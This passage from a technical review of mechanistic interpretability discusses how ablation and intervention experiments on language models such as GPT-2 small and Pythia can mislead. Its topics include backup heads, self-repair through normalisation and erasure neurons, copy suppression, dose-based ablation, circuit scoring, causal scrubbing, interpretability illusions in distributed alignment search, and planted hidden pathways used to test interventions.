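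Gong and colleagues also used the method to make an incomplete circuit respond more like the full model to losing the name movers. Adding the eight heads with the most growth reduced the discrepancy between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.24, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 0.75 to 0.21). Adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. Adding the heads with the largest effects in the damaged model reduced it further, to 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at finding the known backups. A circuit can therefore respond correctly to one ablation without containing the right components.

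Evidence from other models is less decisive. In eight of them, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads that continue repeated sequences, then ten more chosen by growth. Removing these ten always did more damage than removing ten random heads. But removing heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage in three of the eight models, and nearly as much in several others. Redundancy may often be partial enough for single ablations to find most of the important heads.

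The method's main weakness is that the researcher has to supply the main set. A researcher guided only by single ablations may well choose R. With R removed, nothing P or Q writes can reach the output, so neither shows any growth. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, where removing the steering heads instead of the name movers lowered the score for finding the backups from 0.941 to 0.688.

Growth shows only that the damaged model depends on a head more than the intact model does, not what the head's function is. A head that was dormant before the damage was not producing the behaviour. The head also need not do the substitute computation itself. If the backup route needs a constant vector that the main route did not, the component that supplies the vector will show growth as well.

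### Effects that persist despite compensation

If the rest of the network tends to repair damage, a component whose removal still ruins the behaviour might seem to have supplied something the network could not replace. McGrath and colleagues make a more modest version of this point, noting that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablations still give some information about importance.

The difficulty is that the measured effect combines two quantities. If d is what a component contributes and r is the fraction that other components restore, then:

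measured effect = d × (1 − r)

For the name movers, the contribution d is 2.52 and backups replace a share r of about 89%, which leaves an ablation effect of 0.28. A component that contributed only 0.28 and had no backup would have the same effect. A large effect requires both a substantial contribution and a lack of substitutes, but only the contribution is relevant to the component's function.

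The measured effect is a minimum for d only if later components never make the damage worse. The experiments on songbirds showed that a sudden loss can also disable parts that were working normally. When that happens, r is negative and the measured effect is larger than the component's contribution.

A researcher's interpretation of a large effect should depend on which kinds of component tend to have backups. Suppose a behaviour involves 20 working parts and 5 bottlenecks, and that 14 of the working parts have complete backups but none of the bottlenecks do. Ablating one component at a time then produces large effects for only 6 working parts but for all 5 bottlenecks. Working parts make up 80% of the 25 components but only 55% of those with large effects. A large effect is still excellent evidence that a component is relevant to the behaviour, but in this example it lowers the probability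 that the component is a working part.

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Two findings give some reason to expect a bias in this direction. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation, and removing a single weight ruins Llama-7B, which shows how completely a model can depend on a part that nothing replaces. But bottlenecks can have backups too. The name movers are largely copying heads, and so are most of the heads that replace them.

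A researcher can at least separate d from r by repeating the ablation with later components frozen. If the effect stays about the same, compensation and secondary damage are both small, or happen to cancel, and the effect is a fair measure of the component's own contribution. But a component that adds a fixed vector to the logits could pass this check as easily as one whose output depends on the names. And if a component acts only through later ones, as a steering head does, freezing all of them removes the effect, so the researcher has to choose which suspected backups to freeze.

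## Whether compensation begins after ablation or was there before

A later component can compensate for an ablation by starting to help or by ceasing to oppose. If it contributes something it did not contribute before, the ablation has recruited it. If it was already pushing against the ablated component's signal, and stops because the signal has gone, the ablation has only released an existing opposition. In an invented model where the ablated component adds 2.0 to the logit difference, the two accounts look like this:

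| | Recruitment | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated component, intact model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Later component, intact model | 0 | −1.4 |
| Later component, after ablation | 1.4 | 0 |
| Effect of the ablation | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In both columns, the ablation has the same effect and the later component's contribution rises by 1.4. The accounts differ about the intact model, where the two components together add 2.0 under recruitment and 0.6 under release.

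### Compensation for single heads

The broadest measurements come from Rushing and Nanda, who ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of prompts written for one task. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, they used a million tokens of the model's training data. For each token they recorded the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then applied resample ablation to the head and recorded the change in that logit. Their measure of compensation is:

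self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This assumes the replacement activation has a direct effect of about zero, which is usually roughly true because that activation comes from unrelated text.

Many heads in later layers showed partial and very uneven repair. Two heads in Pythia-410M looked repaired on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the repair was larger than the direct effect, so the prediction improved when the head was ablated. Other heads, including one with a substantial direct effect, showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the loss. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

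One of their results fits neither recruitment nor release. Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed repair, although no head or MLP block reads their output. (In this model, the heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel.)

### Repair through normalisation

The only step left after those heads is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Let r be the stream, S its size, and u the vector that converts the stream into the correct token's logit:

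logit = (r · u) / S

An ablation adds some change h to the stream, and the size becomes S′:

new logit = (r · u + h · u) / S′

Let D be the change in the head's direct effect, (h · u) / S. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × D

If the stream's size stays the same, the logit changes by D. If the stream shrinks, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term raises the logit, provided the logit was positive. With a logit of 10, a D of −0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so more than a third of the expected drop is offset. With a ratio of 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07.

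The stream tends to shrink under ablation because components often promote the same token, so a head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, while an unrelated replacement usually does not. Rushing and Nanda checked how often the stream shrank for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It shrank on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

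They suggest that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. This figure is the repair due to normalisation as a share of the head's direct effect, on tokens where that effect is large. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the average. They describe the number as an indication that the effect exists, not a precise estimate.

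Rescaling cannot restore lost information, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor. The same formula applies to logit differences, so rescaling adds less when the difference is small. A ratio of 1.02 adds only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on the indirect object task.

Some neurons still influence the intact model mainly through the normalisation factor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) examined six neurons that write vectors with little direct influence on the logits. When the factor was held fixed, these neurons lost much of their effect, and some kept only a small fraction. The same procedure made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that neurons of this kind are still present in versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to run without normalisation,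 where they cannot act through this factor. Freezing the factor during an ablation therefore removes a distortion for most components but hides most of the real effect of a few.

### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also found clear cases in which a later component had been cancelling part of what the ablated head wrote, and stopped doing so after the ablation. They call the cancelling "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

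To look for it, they ablated a head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens where that block compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron that compensated most. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation, even though the block as a whole usually favoured the correct token.

A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last block's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most helpful neurons vary from token to token. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the selected tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the last block also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled, so the contributions of the most helpful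 neurons can add up to more than the total repair. Erasure neurons are one source of compensation in these blocks, and there are probably others.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains an attention head in GPT-2 small that counteracts some predictions made by earlier layers. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

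Part of the evidence is an idealised calculation from the head's weights. For 96% of tokens in the vocabulary, predicting the token made the head attend to it more than to any other. For 85%, attending to the token put it among the ten that the head suppressed most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained on general web text.

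On the indirect object task, head 10.7 pushes against the right answer, because the name movers have just predicted a name that occurs earlier in the sentence. When the name movers are ablated, the head has much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much every later head's direct contribution rose after the ablation, and found that head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total. This part of the compensation comes from the two heads easing suppression that was already there before the ablation. Copy suppression also lowers the model's loss on ordinary text, so head 10.7 is useful even when nothing has been ablated.

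When the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both responses. The backup heads' extra copying begins after the ablation, but the signal that had been reducing their copying was present before it.

### Opposition between layers

Opposition in intact models extends well beyond a few heads. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream, over about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one had written. Layers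 further apart showed no such pattern.

Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's output up or down before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition to that output grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer often did more than stop opposing it and wrote a vector in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the network. They caution, however, that such a large intervention puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

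The pattern is absent in GPT-2, the model in which researchers have studied backup heads most closely. Single components can still oppose each other there, as head 10.7 shows. A negative similarity between whole layers also doesn't show that they push the answer in opposite directions, since most of what a layer writes may be unrelated to the answer.

### Ablation as a dose

Ablating a signal entirely does not easily show whether a component switches on or responds in proportion. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one attribute. Their score was the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus that of words for the wrong one.

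In each model they identified one or two neurons, the core, that carried 53 to 57% of the score. They then put the core's activation on a scale. Let a be its activation on the current input, b its activation on the partner, m the midpoint (a + b)/2, and Δ the difference b − a. Writing in the value v gives a dose of:

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal that belongs to the partner.

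Suppose the core's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, and Δ for the true statement is −2. Zero ablation then gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0) / (−2) = −2. It injects twice the signal for "false" instead of removing the signal for "true", so it is spoofing even though zero looks like a neutral value.

| Value written in | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
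|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

On the false statement, zero ablation doubles the correct signal. If the score responds linearly, zero ablation lowers the score on the true statement three times as much as neutral removal would (the signal moves from +1 to −2 instead of to 0) and raises the score on the false one. The average change over the pair is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, the same as for neutral removal, so an average score would hide the problem. A researcher who tested only true statements would greatly overestimate the core's importance.

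If the two kinds of statement are equally common, mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from zero. The formula divides by Δ, so a pair with similar activations can receive a very large dose. The largest in these experiments had an absolute value of 5.1. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6.

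### The response to the dose

Ahmad and colleagues next looked at later neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They set the core to a given dose and swapped a later direction's activation with the one from the partner statement. The fall in the score is that direction's contribution at that dose. For most directions it followed a straight line:

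contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they contributed less to the correct verdict when the core's signal was stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights and the other 16, which contributed more, relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

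The strongest counterweight in the Qwen model is a neuron in the last layer. On true statements its fitted baseline is −1.78 and its slope −1.16:

| Dose to the core | Contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|
| +1 | −2.94 |
| 0 | −1.78 |
| −1 | −0.62 |

Removing the core's signal reduces this neuron's opposition by 1.16. A conventional analysis would count that as compensation, although the neuron never helps in this range. Comparable neurons in Llama and Gemma do support the correct verdict at −1. That doesn't require recruitment either, because a component that opposes whatever the core signals will favour "true" once the core signals "false".

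Normalisation explains very little of these responses. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how much a change in the stream's size could have contributed for one neuron in each of three models. It was at most 4.5%, at a dose of −7, and at most 0.6% within the natural range. This doesn't contradict the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because removing a signal tends to shrink the stream, whereas changing the dose replaces the signal with another of similar or greater size. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters for removal.

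They repeated the experiment on the indirect object task, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers of the published circuit, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. One of these, head 10.7, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Two others hardly responded. The last, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the experiment also controlled head 10.7, through which head 11.10 receives much of the core's signal.

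### Whether release explains everything

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is the release of a fixed coupling, and they give the backup name movers in the indirect object task as an example. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that a component with a negative slope contributes less when the core is stronger. Such a component doesn't necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 0.1 at the normal dose and 0.3 when the signal is gone. Its slope is −0.2, so it counts as a counterweight, yet it supports the answer throughout. The backup name movers seem to behave this way, since together they favour the right name even before the ablation. In their case, the ablation is better described as releasing a restraint on how much they help.

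The straight line is also weaker evidence against switching than it seems. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted them reasonably well, and a quadratic curve did better than the line. The test points were averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so if a component switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, its average response could still look smooth. Beyond −1 the responses flatten out, so the law does not cover a zero ablation that corresponds to a dose of −2. The evidence comes from one main task and the indirect object task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose most of the directions for their connection with truth and falsity. They say they cannot rule out components that are inactive until an ablation.

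Rushing and Nanda describe one way such components might arise. Each layer may correct errors that remain in the stream's current answer. In this account, the first head able to perform a step does so and leaves a signal that the step is complete. If an ablation removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head performs the step. They found some support for this when they fed backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. But they also observe informally that the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as previous-token heads, which counts against the account.

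The best measurements of the backups also support this account, which combines recruitment with an existing coupling. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers progressively and found that the backups' contribution rose as more were removed. With the normalisation factor frozen, about 80% of the growth in the backups' ablation effects remained, so rescaling is not the main cause. The graded response suggests that the backups also react to the name movers' output in the intact model. But their larger contribution appears only after ablation, so it should not be part of an account of how the intact model chooses the name.

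### Gross and net contributions

The effect of −0.6 in the invented model means different things under the two accounts. Under recruitment, 0.6 underestimates the component's contribution of 2.0. Under release, the component contributes 2.0 gross and 0.6 net of the opposition it triggers, and both figures are correct for the intact model. The gross figure better measures what the component writes, while the net figure better measures how much the answer depends on the component being present.

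A large effect can therefore also mean two things. Under recruitment, it requires a large contribution that no other component can replace. Under release, it means that later components leave the signal largely unopposed or amplify it. A component that adds 0.5 and drives a relay that adds 1.0 has an effect of 1.5. It would rank well above the component that adds 2.0 and has a counterweight, although no part of either model has changed its function.

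Rushing and Nanda think this is a modest problem for finding circuits, because a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that a partial reduction will not hide them. They accept that it could decide borderline cases. It could also favour bottlenecks, because copy suppression acts on tokens the model is already predicting. It therefore opposes heads that write an answer, but may not oppose a component that supplies a fixed vector. These experiments leave that possibility open, because they concentrate on components that favour particular answers.

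If a component adds a fixed vector, its activation is the same on both inputs of a pair, so Δ is zero and the dose scale cannot show whether compensation began after ablation or was there before.

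## Tests that go beyond removal, and how they can mislead

Removing a component shows how much a behaviour depends on it. Other experiments test whether a set of components is enough to produce the behaviour, or whether a component does the particular job a researcher attributes to it. These tests can rule out some bottlenecks that ablation cannot. But most of them also write artificial values into the model, so they can mislead in their own ways.

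### Keeping only the circuit

The reverse test keeps a component and ablates the rest. In the invented model where P and Q each identify the correct name and R carries the result to the output, ablating R has the largest effect of any single ablation. But keeping only R gives a logit difference of zero, so R is not sufficient for the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues used this kind of experiment to evaluate their 26 heads in GPT-2 small. They replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages and let the circuit run. If LD(M) is the average logit difference of the full model and LD(C) is that of the circuit, their three criteria were:

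- *Faithfulness*: the circuit should perform like the model, so |LD(M) − LD(C)| should be small.
- *Completeness*: the two should still perform alike after losing any set of heads K, which this circuit did not manage for some sets.
- *Minimality*: the circuit should contain no idle heads. For each head v, there should be some set K for which |LD(C without K) − LD(C without K and v)| is large.

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The third criterion is needed because the whole network is trivially faithful and complete. Removing a set K first can reveal the contribution of a redundant head, since one name mover may not seem to matter until the others are gone.

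A pass-through can satisfy all three criteria. R belongs in any faithful circuit for the invented model, and removing it does great damage. Whether a standing condition also belongs in the circuit depends on the replacement value.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because it was built with Tracr. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection tells an attention head the position of each token, which is the same for every text. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, but it can be left out under resampling because another text supplies the same positions. An earlier study had run three automatic circuit-finding methods with resampling but scored them against the correct circuit for zero ablation, which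 made them seem to miss part of the true circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the answer, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

To find which components do input-dependent work, a researcher should therefore replace the activations of the other components with averages or resampled values, not zeros. For indirect object identification, Miller and colleagues similarly advise using zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averages if it should include only what selects the name.

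### How circuit scores vary

The same paper compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. To see how much the choice of procedure matters, Miller and colleagues rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit in several ways. Some gave scores above 100% of the model's logit difference, and others gave scores below zero.

One choice is whether to ablate whole components or single connections. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes this for only one of them. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections at the token positions the circuit specifies matches their hypothesis most closely, and gave a median score well above 100%. Ablating at all token positions gave lower scores.

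The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the score is 100%. But if we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real circuit, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's own logit difference on those sentences was close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single sentences.

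When Oskin removed the neurons and attention channels that contributed most to a prediction, the choice of replacement value made little difference. But when Oskin kept only these parts, the circuit, and replaced everything else, the results varied widely depending on the replacement value.

| Replacement | Prediction changes when the circuit is removed | Prediction survives when only the circuit is kept |
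|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

The circuit looks sufficient for 33% of predictions when the other components are zeroed, but for almost none when their values are resampled. According to Oskin, most of what the model writes at a position pushes away from the predicted token. Zeroing the other components removes this opposition, so the 33% figure overstates how often the circuit could produce the right token in the intact model.

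A search can find smaller sets that are sufficient. Oskin started with components whose removal changed the prediction, added the components that supplied their inputs until the model again predicted the right token, and then dropped every component that wasn't needed. The median set had 8 of the model's 46,080 components. Eight components chosen at random never reproduced the prediction, and the eight with the largest contributions did so 7% of the time. These figures exclude the 12% of predictions that the model made even with every component removed.

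The small sets do not seem to depend entirely on filling the gaps left by removed components with zeros. In a related search, Oskin filled the gaps with the output of a fixed linear map that predicts a layer's usual effect on the residual stream. The median set had 18 components, compared with 16 when the gaps were filled with zeros.

However, a prediction often has more than one sufficient set. When Oskin ran the search from two different starting points, about a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common. At least one set in each such pair must be an incomplete account of how the intact model makes the prediction, and one may contain only backups. The sets are also sufficient only at the position of the prediction, because all earlier positions compute normally. An attention channel in the set could therefore still be a pass-through, since it might just collect a result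 that the model had already computed at an earlier position.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit is a list of parts, and two researchers could agree on the list but disagree about what each part does. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a more detailed hypothesis. In outline, the procedure is:

1. State which components matter and which feature of the input each of them carries.
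2. Replace each of these components' outputs with its output on another input that has the same value of that feature.
3. Replace everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

Suppose we hypothesize that the steering heads carry only the position of the repeated name. The repeated name comes first in both "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and "When Susan and Paul went to the park, Susan gave the ball to", so the heads' outputs on the two sentences should be interchangeable. To test this, we replace the heads' outputs on the first sentence with their outputs on the second. If the model still answers "John", the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If the heads also carried the name "Mary" and later components used it, performance should fall.

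Scrubbing can help to detect a standing condition. The researcher tests the rival hypothesis that a component carries nothing relevant that varies between inputs. If that is true, the component's output on one sentence can be replaced with its output on any other sentence in the task. If performance doesn't drop, the component is at most a standing condition for that task, unless something else compensates.

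Scrubbing can also expose some pass-throughs. If the hypothesis is that a head computes the position by itself, the earlier heads should be irrelevant, so scrubbing randomises them. A head that only relays their result will then relay the wrong one, and the model's performance will fall.

The main weakness is that vague hypotheses pass easily. If a researcher claims that a head needs every detail of the sentence, the test can only replace the head's output with its output on the same sentence, which changes nothing. A good score therefore means little unless the hypothesis permits many replacements. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in an average score. The full method takes a lot of compute because it treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

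### Predicting a particular wrong answer

Scrubbing checks that performance survives the changes that a hypothesis says are harmless. A researcher can also make a change that should produce a particular mistake. Take the sentence about the apple again and choose this donor:

"When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the apple to"

The correct answer is still "John", but the repeated name now comes second. If a component steers the name movers away from the name in a certain position, its output on the donor will steer them away from the second name. The second name in the original sentence is John, so inserting that output there should make the model answer "Mary".

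| What the component carries | Expected answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| A fixed signal | John |
| The correct answer | John |
| The identity of the repeated name | John |
| The position of the repeated name | Mary |

Only the last hypothesis predicts "Mary". A flip to "Mary" would be evidence against both a standing condition and a pass-through that copies the finished answer. It would not rule out a relay for the position signal, and the researcher would still have to find out where that signal came from.

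Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for a single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that carries the position signal between the steering heads and the name movers. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping the activation along it produces the predicted answers. On sentences with new names and templates, swapping along the direction gave the predicted wrong name 74.8% of the time. The direction was also similar to one they had calculated from the name movers' attention, without training on the model's answers. This is much more specific evidence than a large drop in the logit difference.

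### The right answer by the wrong route

Makelov and colleagues also showed that a swap can produce the predicted answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also varies with x, but nothing downstream uses it. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero.

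Now let x be 1 and take a donor with x = 5. Swapping the third unit gives an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units also gives 5. The donor differs from the original along this direction only because the first unit differs, but the swap changes both units equally. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), so the second unit, which is never active in the intact network, is now on, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the first two units carry the number.

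An MLP block can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the MLP block of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to be important for the task. The table gives the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

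| Swap | Fall in logit difference | Predicted wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the direction in the MLP block nearly halves the logit difference, but swapping the whole block slightly increases it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output on its own also eliminates most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which are very unlikely to contain a learned mechanism for tracking names.

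### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Several developers of DAS rejected the term "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, first argue that the test for illusions would reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, the third unit does carry the number, but part of its direction, a combination of the second and third units, has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

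This calculation depends on leaving the vector short. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction using a vector of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the output 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. But the direction halfway between the first two units also passes, because removing the ineffective part of either direction leaves the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, whose output is a single number. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test in the toy example, though not their calculation. It does not discredit the result for GPT-2, where swapping the entire MLP block gives separate evidence that the block contributes little.

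Their second objection is that the MLP direction produced the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also criticise the use of the logit difference, which can halve without changing the model's answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

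Wu and colleagues' own experiments partly support the graded measure. They trained DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and no single head gave the predicted answer. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. Yet both are steering heads in the published circuit. A component can therefore fail a strict test of prediction because it carries only part of a signal.

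The choice of measure matters less in Makelov and colleagues' experiment on facts, because swaps along single directions in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL did change the answers. The effect again disappeared without the ineffective part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so training may have produced a direction that only outputs the donor's answer. Their objection is a good reason to require that a direction work on inputs outside its training set, but it also shows that an optimised swap can easily succeed without revealing how the model retrieves a fact.

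### Harmless and harmful divergence

Hidden pathways are one result of a more general problem with interventions, which can move activations away from their natural distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them did this. To some extent this is unavoidable. If natural activations fill a circle, combining the first coordinate of one point on its edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the circle.

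Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Their example of a hidden pathway has three units, each active only when its input is above a threshold. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. A common intervention adds the difference between the average activations for class A and class B to a class B input.

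| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both B inputs into A. For the first, it activates unit 3, which no natural input activates. For the second, it activates unit 1, which natural A inputs also activate. This difference is not visible in the output.

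An intervention can also look harmless on the prompts tested but cause problems on others. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a number representing context to this example. At low values of that number, the altered first input was still classified as A. At somewhat higher values it was classified as C, which would not have happened at those values without the intervention. A researcher would have to test every context to rule this out.

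Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may not matter if the claim is only that changing a direction can control the model's output, but it undermines the claim that the model uses the direction to produce its answer. Grant and colleagues reduced divergence with a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones, but they acknowledge that this does not rule out hidden pathways. They also did not find a general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

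### Planted pathways

In a real model, researchers usually don't know which successful interventions used the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she".

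Each planted pathway switches on only when a later layer's input exceeds the highest value it reaches on any test prompt, so the pathways stay off until someone intervenes. To check whether an intervention relied on them, Liu and Chen switched them off and ran the intervention again. If a successful intervention no longer gave the expected answer, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in all.

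An altered activation's distance from natural ones does not reliably show whether a success is genuine or came through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored warning signs of this kind by the chance that a planted-pathway success ranks above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural activation never scored above 0.62. On the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the planted-pathway successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. Some more elaborate distance measures did better, but not consistently. These results also cast doubt on keeping activations close to natural ones as a remedy, since an activation can be close to natural and still succeed through the wrong mechanism.

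Their alternative looks at later layers. It repeats the intervention while restricting each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. If the answer depended on unusual activity, the logit difference should shrink:

reliance = loss of logit difference in favour of the chosen answer / typical natural logit difference

The reliance score is zero if the restriction does not reduce the logit difference. Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 3.0, which falls to 0.5 under the restriction, and a normal prediction typically has a difference of 2.0. The reliance score is (3.0 − 0.5)/2.0 = 1.25, so unusual activity supplied more than the entire logit difference of a normal prediction.

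A stricter version first replaces each later layer's activity with the closest match that fits the pattern of similar natural runs. The scores were:

| Planted pathway | Nearest natural activation | Restricting neurons to their range | Matching natural patterns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some neurons leave their natural range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Every neuron stays within its range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

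The downstream test works well in the first row partly because it checks for neurons outside their normal range, and those pathways push neurons outside it. The second row is a harder test because only the combination of activity is unnatural. Matching patterns first helped on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but no method was reliable on Qwen's pronoun task.

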